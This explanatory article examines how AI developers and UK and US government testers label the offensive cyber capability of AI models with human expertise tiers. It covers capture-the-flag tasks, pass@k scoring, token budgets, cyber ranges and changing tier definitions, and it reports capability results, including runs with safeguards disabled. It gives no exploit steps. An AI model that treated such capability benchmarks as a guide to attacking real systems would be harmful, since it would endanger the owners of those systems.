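# Expertise-tier labels for the offensive cyber capability of AI models

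## What the labels describe and who uses them

Expertise-tier labels are names for levels of human skill, such as "high school", "apprentice" or "expert", that AI developers and government testers use to describe how well an AI model can hack. Testers usually group prepared hacking exercises by the kind of person who should be able to solve them, then report how many the model solved in each group. The labels help people outside computer security understand the results, because the names of the exercises would mean nothing to them. Developers also use similar terms to set the level of capability at which they must add safeguards or withhold a model.

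In December 2024 OpenAI published results for its model o1 on three groups of exercises, labelled high school, collegiate and professional. o1 did best on the high-school group. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, later wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 models had begun to complete "expert-level tasks", which it described as typically requiring ten or more years of experience.

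OpenAI's and UK AISI's labels both describe the exercises. OpenAI's groups refer to the entrants for whom organisers wrote the competitions, and UK AISI's tiers refer to the skill and experience a person would need to solve the exercise. Most readers would take the results as comparisons with people, but they don't establish that o1 hacks about as well as a bright teenager and falls short of a professional, or that a model can now do the work of someone with a decade in the field. UK AISI's milestone also required only one solved task, since it marked the first model to complete *any* expert-level task. By April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a model from the developer Anthropic succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. The description "can complete expert-level tasks" fits both that model and the first one to reach the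 milestone.

### The testers and their documents

The most important developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Each has a safety framework, a standing policy that sets capability thresholds and commits the company to safeguards, or to limits on release, once a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. According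 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was redrafting its framework in August 2026 after concluding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Developers publish the results of a model's safety tests in a report on that model called a system card, and the government institutes publish their own reports and blog posts. A threshold in a framework and a percentage in a system card may both refer to novices and experts, but somebody has to decide whether the percentage meets the threshold.

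UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, has tested models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the time of its trends report. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows the US government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and cybersecurity is one of its named concerns. The two institutes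 often work together. They tested o1 jointly before its release in 2024, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their joint work on a Chinese model in July 2026.

Irregular, a private firm formerly called Pattern Labs, contributed to many of these results. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that it runs simulated attacks on and with AI models. OpenAI cites its tests in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind researchers have used its platform. Anthropic worked with it on the tests in Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Irregular and another firm, Crystal Peak Security, also helped build the harder exercises in UK AISI's own collection. When a developer and an institute reach similar verdicts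 on a model, the agreement may therefore be partly due to a shared supplier.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that comes from competitions for human hackers. The organiser prepares a system with a weakness in it and hides a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who has exploited the weakness or worked out the puzzle should be able to read it. Competitions commonly sort the tasks into categories:

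- Web tasks concern faults in websites and the software behind them.
- Cryptography tasks ask the solver to defeat a flawed use of encryption.
- In reverse engineering, the solver works out what a program does without its original source code.
- Binary exploitation, which competitors call "pwn", means making a compiled program misbehave in a way that gives the solver control.
- Forensics tasks ask the solver to recover information from files or recorded traffic.

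There is usually a "miscellaneous" category as well. All of these categories appear in Cybench, a public collection of 40 competition tasks that researchers at Stanford University assembled. US AISI used Cybench to test o1. UK AISI instead classifies its tasks by the skill an attacker would use, such as vulnerability discovery or network operations.

The flag lets a program score each attempt by comparing the text the model submits with the right answer. Nobody has to judge the quality of the work, and testers can run hundreds of attempts and score them all by the same rule. But the result is all or nothing, so a model that gets through every step but the last scores the same as one that never found the weakness. A correct flag also doesn't show whether the task resembled anything a real attacker would face, which is why US AISI also had specialists, including some from the National Security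 Agency, read the records of the attempts on Cybench and comment on the tasks' difficulty and realism.

The format also covers some attack skills barely or not at all. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1, UK AISI used 47 tasks. None covered social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and only two involved writing malicious code.

A language model by itself only produces text, so to attempt a CTF task it has to work as an agent inside software, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands. In the o1 tests, the scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replied with a command, which the scaffold ran on an isolated computer system. The scaffold then added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model, repeating this process until the model submitted the flag or ran out of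 steps. The tools were similar to those a human competitor would have: a command line with standard security software, a Python interpreter, a file editor, and Ghidra, a program for analysing compiled code. The instructions were sparse, and some prompts contained little more than the flag's location and a request to find it.

The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and, without changing the model itself, raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

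### Attempts and budgets

Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task and report the results in one of two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

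A model's pass@10 score can be much higher than its pass@1 score. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a task it solves one time in ten, that chance is about 65% over ten attempts. On Cybench, o1 scored 35% by pass@1 and 45% by pass@10. The best of the older models that US AISI tested alongside it scored 30% and 35%, respectively. Comparing o1's pass@1 with the older model's pass@10 would make the two appear equal.

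The better measure depends on the purpose. US AISI and UK AISI preferred pass@10 for tasks where a user can easily check whether an attempt has worked and try again, which is true of much hacking. Pass@1 better indicates how reliable the model is, and it would matter more to an attacker who might be noticed after one failure.

The other setting is the token budget. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the budget caps how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. Some testers limit the number of steps instead. US AISI, for example, stopped o1 after 100 messages. For years the exact limit made little difference, because models got stuck early and a larger budget only raised the cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that this had changed with the models of late 2025. Models solved about 8%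 of UK AISI's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the test stopped too soon, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing the token budget. The budget can also vary within a single set of results. In its Mythos Preview evaluation, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its two lower tiers and 50 million on its two upper tiers.

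A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps, across several machines, into a whole attack. It tests whether the model can combine the skills that CTF tasks test in isolation and sustain a long operation. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Progress since then has been fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run. That range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran both models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

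### Task, score, model and attacker

An expertise tier can describe four different things, and the joint report on o1 contains examples of the first three. The first is a task. For example, UK AISI's reviewers rated a task named "SQL Injection 3" as apprentice level in vulnerability discovery. This label is a judgement about what a person would need to solve the task, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether an AI model has ever attempted it.

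Once a model has attempted the tasks, the tier can describe its score. o1's pass@10 on the apprentice-level vulnerability discovery tasks was 36%. This measurement holds for those tasks, that scaffold and ten attempts per task.

The institute's headline for the same result was that o1 could solve challenges "up to cybersecurity apprentice level difficulty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording uses the tier to describe the model's ability rather than the difficulty of individual tasks. It is accurate, since o1 did solve some tasks of that difficulty, but it omits the 36% figure and the fact that o1 failed nearly two thirds of the apprentice-level discovery tasks in all ten attempts. A newspaper could shorten the headline to "an apprentice-level hacker" and believe it had kept the meaning.

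Finally, some tiers, such as "novice" and "moderately skilled operator", describe an attacker, the person or group who might misuse the model. The relevant measure for these tiers is uplift, which is how much more the attacker can do with the model than without it. US AISI and UK AISI did not measure uplift for o1. They warned that tasks at a given level might not reflect the real work of the people the level refers to, and UK AISI planned separate studies with human participants. How to run such studies is still under discussion. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide in November 2026 and asked for public comments.

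A single sentence can conflate all four, as in this invented example: "The model solved expert-level tasks, so it is an expert-level hacker, and a novice who uses it can now attack like an expert." The first claim may be true, but it omits how many tasks the model solved, in how many attempts and on what budget. Calling the model an expert-level hacker also requires evidence that it solves such tasks reliably and that the tasks cover most of what experts do. The claim about the novice requires a different kind of evidence, because a novice has to know what to ask for, get past the model's safeguards and recognise when an answer is wrong, and no novice took part in the test.

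## Labels taken from a competition's intended entrants

The simplest way to give a task an expertise tier is to borrow one from the contest the task came from. Many hacking competitions have a declared audience. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF for high-school students, for example, and New York University runs CSAW for university students. The contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, is for experts. The method works as follows:

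1. The tester chooses public contests with different audiences.
2. The tester copies tasks from each contest, along with the files and servers needed to run them.
3. Each task takes the label of its contest's audience, so everything from a school contest becomes a "high-school" task.
4. The model attempts every task, and the tester averages the results within each label.

The anchor, the fact about people that gives the tier its meaning, is the organisers' decision about whom to invite, so nobody has to judge how hard each task is. A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks from a high-school contest scores 60% at "high-school level". That score gives a warm-up puzzle the same weight as one that no entrant solved.

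UK AISI used almost exactly this method in 2024. By August 2025, an expert on OpenAI's staff was deciding whether to label each task "high school", "collegiate" or "professional", although those labels sound as if they came from the same method.

### UK AISI's test in May 2024

For its first technical blog post, AISI (2024) tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour. It gave them 83 tasks from picoCTF and 12 from CSAW. Each model had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For the harder tasks, AISI switched from a basic scaffold to one that included specialised competition software.

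The most capable models solved more than half of the picoCTF tasks. On the CSAW tasks, the models sometimes succeeded at reverse engineering but made no progress in any other category. There were only twelve CSAW tasks, with two or three in each category, so the finding that models failed outside reverse engineering is based on very few tasks. One more success would have raised a model's CSAW score by eight percentage points.

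Entrants often publish their solutions after a contest, so a model may have read the answers to public tasks during training. AISI therefore had experts write ten private tasks. The models did about as well on these, which the institute took as a sign that leaked solutions did not explain the results. The check is useful, but ten tasks is a small sample. It also assumes that the private tasks were about as hard as the public ones, and their difficulty can't be inferred from a contest's intended entrants because they weren't written for a contest.

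The institute also cautioned that contest organisers design these tasks to teach, so the tasks may miss the skills that matter most in real attacks.

In describing its method, AISI wrote of problems "aimed at" high-school and university students, but it concluded that models struggled with "university-level problems". That conclusion treats the contests' intended entrants as a measure of difficulty, which is valid only if a contest's audience determines how hard its tasks are.

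### Easy and hard tasks in the same contest

A competition's difficulty is loosely related to its intended entrants. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives the usual ranking. School contests such as picoCTF are the easiest, with well-known weaknesses that take only a few steps to exploit. University contests such as CSAW are moderately hard, and expert contests such as DEF CON are the hardest.

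However, the contest in that study was a university event with more expert-level tasks than such events usually have. A tester who labelled tasks by their intended entrants would have labelled all of these expert-level tasks "collegiate".

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, in which teams choose from a board of separate tasks and work against a time limit. The board usually includes both easy and hard tasks, because organisers want beginners to solve something and the best teams to still be working near the end. The competition tasks in Cybench, for example, took their fastest human solvers from a few minutes to about a day.

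A model's score for a tier depends on which of the competition's tasks the tester used. Two testers could both report "collegiate" results from the same competition but get very different scores for the same model if one used mostly warm-up tasks and the other mostly final ones.

The label also describes who may enter a contest rather than who succeeds in it. A school contest can include a task that only one team solved, or that none did. Contestants usually work in teams, so a task that many teams solved may have been beyond most of their members working alone. A contest result may therefore reflect the combined work of the best pupils in the country, although "high-school level" suggests an ordinary pupil.

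### OpenAI's three tiers

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 tasks from high-school, collegiate and professional contests, covering web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The model could use tools for up to 30 rounds in each attempt. It often began with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but it often failed to try another strategy when the first didn't work. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

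By August 2025 OpenAI was describing its tiers in terms of skill. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an in-house cybersecurity expert manually judged whether each task required high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skills. OpenAI repeated this description in its system cards until April 2026.

Sorting by hand can correct for mixed contests, since the expert can move a very hard task from a student event into the professional tier. But a "collegiate" task is then one that OpenAI's expert thinks requires a college student's skills, whoever the contest was for. The cards mention only one expert and don't list the tasks, so outsiders can't check the sorting.

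OpenAI also removed some tasks before testing. Every collegiate and professional task had to involve at least two chained steps of exploitation and could not be solved by copying a textbook example. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, most, but not all, of the high-school tasks met this requirement. Part of any gap between high-school and collegiate scores may therefore come from the filter, which removed the easiest collegiate tasks but kept some easy high-school ones.

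#### How OpenAI counts a success

The scoring is generous to a model that succeeds only occasionally. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company explains that it runs each task 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", a rollout being one attempt. The usual formula estimates the chance that 12 attempts drawn at random from the 16 include at least one success. If c of the 16 attempts succeeded, that chance is

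1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 16 gives 0.75, and two give 0.95. If "best set" instead means the 12 best attempts, one success gives full credit.

A model that solved every professional task exactly once in 16 tries would therefore score at least 75%, although each attempt would succeed only about 6% of the time. In the same card, OpenAI reports pass@1 for another test, which uses known weaknesses in web applications, because it wants to measure consistency there.

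#### Whether the tiers order difficulty

OpenAI's system card for o1 reports that the model scored 46% on high-school tasks, 13% on collegiate tasks and 13% on professional tasks, with 12 attempts at each. o1-preview, an earlier version, scored 50%, 25% and 16%. o1 did equally well on collegiate and professional tasks, but it should have done worse on the professional ones if the labels ranked tasks by how hard they are for a model. o1-preview also scored higher than o1 in every tier, so a reader using these scores to track progress would have seen a decline.

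Chance could explain some of this, because the tiers were probably small. Suppose each held 57 tasks, a third of the number that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. A different selection of equally hard tasks could then easily shift the gap between the upper two tiers by 12 to 15 percentage points. That is enough to produce o1-preview's nine-point gap between collegiate and professional tasks, or to hide a real gap for o1, which scored the same on both. The gaps between high-school and collegiate tasks, 33 points for o1 and 25 for o1-preview, are too large for chance to explain. On these figures, the high-school tasks were clearly easier for both models than the rest, but the professional tasks may or may not have been harder than the collegiate ones.

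There are also reasons to expect models and people to find different tasks difficult. In UK AISI's test, difficulty for models varied greatly by category. Cryptography was the hardest overall, and reverse engineering was the only category of university task on which models made progress. A tier with many reverse-engineering tasks could therefore have been easier for those models than a tier with few, whatever the level of the entrants. A model may also solve a famous professional task because solutions to it have been published, but fail an obscure student task.

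#### The case for contest labels

These labels are easy for outsiders to understand. They also cost almost nothing, because the organisers have already written the tasks and declared the audience, and the tester does not need to recruit people to rate or try them. When a tester names the contest, as UK AISI did, anyone can look up the tasks and attempt them.

The tester also doesn't choose a competition's declared audience. A developer that wants its model to look weaker or stronger can't change whom picoCTF is for, although it can still choose which picoCTF tasks to use. OpenAI gave up some of this protection when it had its own expert sort the tasks, but the resulting tiers may follow difficulty more closely.

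The labels worked fairly well for broad comparisons. Results from both UK AISI and OpenAI show that in 2024 the leading models could do many school-level tasks and few of the harder ones. The labels are least useful for small differences between neighbouring tiers.

### From three tiers to none

OpenAI rebuilt its task set in July 2025 for the system card of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI later said the new set included more recent contests, balanced the types of task across difficulty levels, and left out tasks that were trivial or tested nothing meaningful.

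The next month, OpenAI dropped the high-school tier from the results in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, explaining that these tasks had become too easy to be informative about cybersecurity risk. It still reported the collegiate and professional tiers. Its o3 model did best on the collegiate tasks, followed by gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI ran the same tests on "cybermax", a version of gpt-oss it had trained on hacking tasks to see how capable a misuser could make the model. The training material included the high-school and collegiate tasks, so OpenAI left cybermax out of the collegiate results. On the professional tasks, cybermax scored three percentage points lower than o3. Public tasks are easy to train on, and once a developer has trained a model on them, the tier no longer measures how that model handles unfamiliar problems.

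OpenAI had dropped the collegiate tier by December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 11 December, said the company would focus on professional tasks because capabilities had risen and it had invested in more rigorous tests. The test was now called "Capture the Flag (Professional)", although its description still covered high-school, collegiate and professional challenges. The description in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, mentioned only the professional level.

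#### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that performance on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It does not name a tier or give the number of attempts.

The figures most likely refer to the professional tier. OpenAI published them on 10 December, one day before it announced its focus on professional tasks, and both models came out after the July rebuild. If the figures do refer to that tier, and OpenAI used its usual scoring, 76% is a pass@12 result and does not show how often a single try succeeds.

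Part of the increase may come from the models' ability to work for longer. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could continue working across several windows by compressing its earlier work, a technique OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI credited compaction with part of the next Codex model's success on the professional tasks, because it let the model keep making progress where it would otherwise have collapsed. The gain is real, since an attacker benefits from being able to work for longer as much as from knowledge. But "professional" describes the skills a task requires, and a model that has those skills may still fail the task because it fills its context window.

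#### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI kept the professional tier, and the expert's judgement behind it, through the spring of 2026, although the tier's test had stopped being informative by April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 saturated the test, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI therefore did not run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computing power.

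In July, for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI replaced the tasks with 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from earlier in the year, had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. It renamed the test "Capture the Flag (Internal)" and no longer mentioned an expert sorting the tasks, but it still called them "professional level" in an overview table. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, scored 96.7%.

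By then, the label "professional" no longer had much to do with people, because what the 63 tasks had in common was their difficulty for an earlier AI model. Sol's score is good evidence that it was far more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, but weaker evidence of how it compares with a professional, because a model can fail a task for reasons that would not hinder a person.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) ended the series. The company retired the internal CTF test because models had saturated it, and none of the replacement tests has a high-school, collegiate or professional label. Most of them use weaknesses in real software, such as browser engines and the Linux kernel. One, ExploitBench, has five tiers, but they measure how far the model gets towards full control of a program.

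OpenAI kept the flag format for some tests. Sandbox Bench, a new internal test, has 22 CTF-style challenges built on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and 21 of them involve previously unknown weaknesses. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. These results show what kind of software a model can break, but not how it compares with a student or a professional.

The table lists the main changes in OpenAI's tiers. Its scores are historical, and most of the models in it are no longer OpenAI's strongest.

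| Model | Tiers that OpenAI reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | High school, collegiate, professional (172 tasks) | Cybersecurity risk rated low |
| o1-preview (2024) | High school, collegiate, professional | 50%, 25%, 16% in 12 attempts |
| o1 (December 2024) | High school, collegiate, professional | 46%, 13%, 13% in 12 attempts |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Collegiate, professional | Second to o3 on collegiate tasks |
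| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably professional | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Probably professional | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Professional | OpenAI's best result up to then, by pass@12 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Professional | Saturated, by pass@12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | "Professional level" (63 new tasks) | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None | CTF test retired |

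OpenAI has changed the tasks behind its professional scores twice while keeping the same label. It tested o1 on the tasks used before the July 2025 rebuild, GPT-5 through GPT-5.5 on later ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 63 that replaced those. OpenAI removed trivial tasks in the first change and chose harder ones in the second, so the rise from o1's 13% to Sol's 96.7% probably understates how much the models improved.

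## Labels defined by years of experience

By December 2024, UK AISI had stopped labelling tasks according to who a contest was meant for. It kept 15 tasks from CSAW, the university contest, and added 32 that its own staff and outside specialists had written privately. Reviewers rated every task on a single scale, whose middle levels refer to years of work in cybersecurity. When the institute reports that a model can do "apprentice-level" or "expert-level" hacking tasks, it takes those labels from this scale.

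### Seven levels and nine domains

US AISI and UK AISI published the scale in their joint report on o1. It runs from 0 to 6:

| Level | Name | Definition in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No skill | No cybersecurity skills in the domain |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | A novice with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity but some technical expertise, such as a software engineer |
| 2 | Cybersecurity apprentice | 1 to 3 years' professional experience |
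| 3 | Cybersecurity practitioner | 3 to 10 years' professional experience |
| 4 | Cybersecurity expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of different areas of cybersecurity |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | Name only |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | Name only |

The scale uses different criteria at different levels. Level 1 refers to a person's general background, levels 2 and 3 to years in the profession, and level 4, in this first version, to depth of knowledge. Levels 5 and 6 refer to governments. A government's hacking ability depends on its budget and staff as well as individual skill, so one person could not move from level 4 to level 5 by working more years.

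UK AISI had no tasks at levels 5 and 6 because, it explained, attackers at those levels are so sophisticated and spend so much that automated tests of their abilities are inherently difficult to prepare. Most of the 47 tasks were at levels 1 and 2, few were at level 3, and only two were at level 4. In practice, "expert" was the highest label a model could earn, and a model that solved every task would have earned it whether it had only just managed the hardest two or could have solved much harder ones.

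The scale applies separately in nine domains:

- vulnerability discovery
- vulnerability exploitation
- social engineering
- writing and using malicious code
- network operations
- mastery of operating systems
- knowledge of critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems
- planning a cyber attack
- carrying out a long attack that needs several skills

No task tests all nine domains. A reviewer assigns a task a level in each domain it tests, so a task can be "practitioner level" in vulnerability discovery and higher or lower in another domain. The tests of o1 did not cover social engineering or critical infrastructure.

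### How a task gets its levels

The rating procedure has two stages, with an extra source of information for the public tasks:

1. The person who wrote the task, or who adapted it from the contest, proposes the initial ratings.
2. One cybersecurity researcher at UK AISI compares the proposals across the whole suite and adjusts them for consistency.
3. For the 15 CSAW tasks, the reviewers also consider how the human contestants did.

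The result is a prediction of how capable an attacker would have to be to solve the task. The procedure does not include a trial in which apprentices and practitioners attempt the tasks.

Having one researcher calibrate all the ratings makes them comparable, but they could all share the same error about what people at each level can do. If that researcher expects too much of apprentices, tasks across the suite that need a practitioner will carry the apprentice label. The initial proposals may err in the same direction, since a puzzle looks easier to its author, who knows the answer.

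The contest results provide an outside check, but they cover fewer than a third of the tasks. Contestants may also have had hints that the model did not, because UK AISI cut the instructions on public tasks down to match its usual sparse prompts. If so, the contest results would understate how hard the tested version was.

UK AISI had good reasons to write most of its tasks privately, since private tasks can represent particular kinds of misuse and a model is less likely to have seen them in training. However, outside specialists can't examine these tasks to check whether each one needs an apprentice or a practitioner.

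### What a single tier hides

The joint report lists ratings for six example tasks. In one, "Chroot Jail", the solver has to break out of a restriction that confines a program to one part of a computer's file system. The reviewers rated the task at apprentice level in vulnerability exploitation and operating systems, but at technical non-expert level in network operations.

A headline that gave "Chroot Jail" a single tier would presumably use its highest rating, apprentice, which would hide that the networking part is suitable for a novice. It would also put the task in the same tier as "Remote Code Execution", another of the examples, which is at apprentice level only in vulnerability discovery and at non-expert level in three other domains. A person could easily have the skills for one of these tasks but not the other.

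Failed tasks also bias the domain scores, because a model gets no partial credit if it doesn't capture the flag. A model that handles the networking in "Chroot Jail" but can't exploit the weakness fails the task, and the failure counts against it in network operations too. UK AISI, which gave this example, expected the bias to be limited, partly because some tasks test only one domain and partly because a model's skills in different domains usually rise together. For operating systems, though, all but one of the 29 tasks also required skills from another domain, so that score is a poor measure of operating systems skill alone.

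The same loss of detail affects statements about models. Given ten attempts per task, o1 solved 79% of the non-expert tasks in vulnerability discovery and 71% of those in exploitation. At apprentice level it solved 36% and 38%. In two other domains, planning attacks and carrying them out, it was competent at the non-expert tasks but solved nothing at apprentice level or above. UK AISI drew no firm conclusion from this because its tests did not cover those two domains thoroughly. Still, someone told that o1 had reached "apprentice level" might well assume it could plan and carry out an attack as a junior professional would.

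The joint report is also inconsistent about o1's overall score on apprentice tasks. Its summary gives 46%, while its detailed results give 36% for the 13 tasks at that level. Solving six of the 13 would give 46%, but no whole number of solved tasks would give 36%. Since 36% is also o1's score for vulnerability discovery alone, 46% is probably the correct score for the whole tier.

The labels are also shorthand, and UK AISI did not guarantee that the tasks match the actual work of the people they describe. Someone with five years in the profession might spend most of the week reviewing alerts and configuring systems, and never need to recover a flag.

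### How the definitions have changed

The names of the four tiers that UK AISI uses have stayed the same since 2024, but its descriptions of them have not.

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 described apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience and expert-level tasks as typically requiring more than ten. The joint report had said one to three years for apprentice-level tasks. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same day, referred to tasks "intended for experts with over ten years of experience". The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said a model had completed an expert-level task "requiring up to 10 years of experience".

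In July 2026, AISI returned to roughly its original definitions. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* again defines an apprentice as someone with about one to three years of experience and a practitioner as someone with three to ten. It defines an expert as someone with ten or more. Its example of a technical non-expert is now a data analyst.

| Source | Technical non-expert | Apprentice | Expert |
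|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, December 2024 | Novice, such as a software engineer | 1 to 3 years | Veteran with deep knowledge |
| AISI, Trends Report, December 2025 | Novice | Under 1 year | More than 10 years |
| Government press release, December 2025 | Not mentioned | Not defined | Up to 10 years |
| AISI, July 2026 | Novice, such as a data analyst | Roughly 1 to 3 years | 10 years or more |

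The change to "apprentice" made the newest apprentice result in the Trends Report's headlines look weaker, but it made progress look faster. Completing half the tasks suited to someone in their first year sounds less impressive than completing half the tasks suited to someone with up to three years of experience. According to the report's list of milestones, models completed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and started completing expert-level tasks in 2025. Under the December 2025 definitions, that is a jump from less than one year of experience to more than ten. Under the definitions from 2024 and July 2026, the starting point would be one to three years.

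If an apprentice has less than a year's experience and a practitioner has at least three, the shorter definition also leaves someone with two years' experience without a tier. UK AISI later went back to one to three years, so in December it was probably simplifying the wording, not re-rating its tasks.

The press release changed the report's "more than ten years" of experience to "up to 10 years", turning a minimum into a maximum. Under the report's wording, someone with nine years would typically not be ready for the task. The press release's wording would also fit a task that needed only four years, which is practitioner level on UK AISI's scale. Read literally, the press release announced a smaller achievement than the report did, although the difference was surely unintended.

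In 2024 the tasks at the technical non-expert level included analysing a deliberately obscured program in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor carries out, and forging a certificate of the kind that websites use to prove their identity. Many software engineers could work out how to do these things with some reading, but a data analyst, who works mostly with databases and statistics, would probably find them much harder. If the tier still includes tasks like these, using a data analyst as the new example makes them sound easier than they are, and makes a model that solves them sound less capable.

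In 2024 an expert was defined as someone with deep knowledge of different areas of cybersecurity. Another definition, ten or more years of work, measures experience instead of knowledge. The July 2026 post still uses both, with deep knowledge in the main text and the years in a footnote. Headlines have used the years, which are easier to quote.

### Results from 2023 to early 2026

According to the Trends Report, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. These are pass@1 scores for the best model up to each date. The 46% score for o1 from December 2024 isn't comparable because it is a pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A pass@1 score of 50% therefore indicates a considerably better model than a pass@10 score of 46%.

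UK AISI later wrote that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, so the first success came between then and the report's publication in December.

In the same year that a model first solved an expert-level puzzle, models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. UK AISI's Trends Report describes a cyber range in which a complete attack involved collecting nine flags, and gives results for the first three. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest of these three but rarely got the other two.

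The report also estimated how long a cyber task could take an expert before models failed at it half the time. The limit rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The years in the tier definitions refer instead to the experience a person needs to do a task. A task that needs ten years' experience might take someone with that experience only an hour or two, so a model that solves it has not necessarily done a large amount of work.

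Progress was faster in the following months. In its study with Irregular in early 2026, UK AISI wrote that the best models could complete apprentice tasks "frequently" and expert tasks "occasionally". In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts per task.

The institute's post on Mythos Preview shows the lower tiers only in a chart. The Decoder put the scores at about 85% for apprentice tasks and 95% for technical non-expert tasks. The model scored only a little lower on expert tasks than on apprentice ones, but it had twenty times the token budget on the expert tasks. With equal budgets, the gap would probably have been wider.

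The 73% also comes from an early version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the institute had since received a newer version with stronger cyber results. The newer version completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic released the newer version to participants in Project Glasswing. The most quoted expert-tier score therefore probably understates the capability of the model those participants received.

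OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the same month. UK AISI tested it before release with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card:

| Model | Expert tasks, single attempt | Expert tasks, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% |

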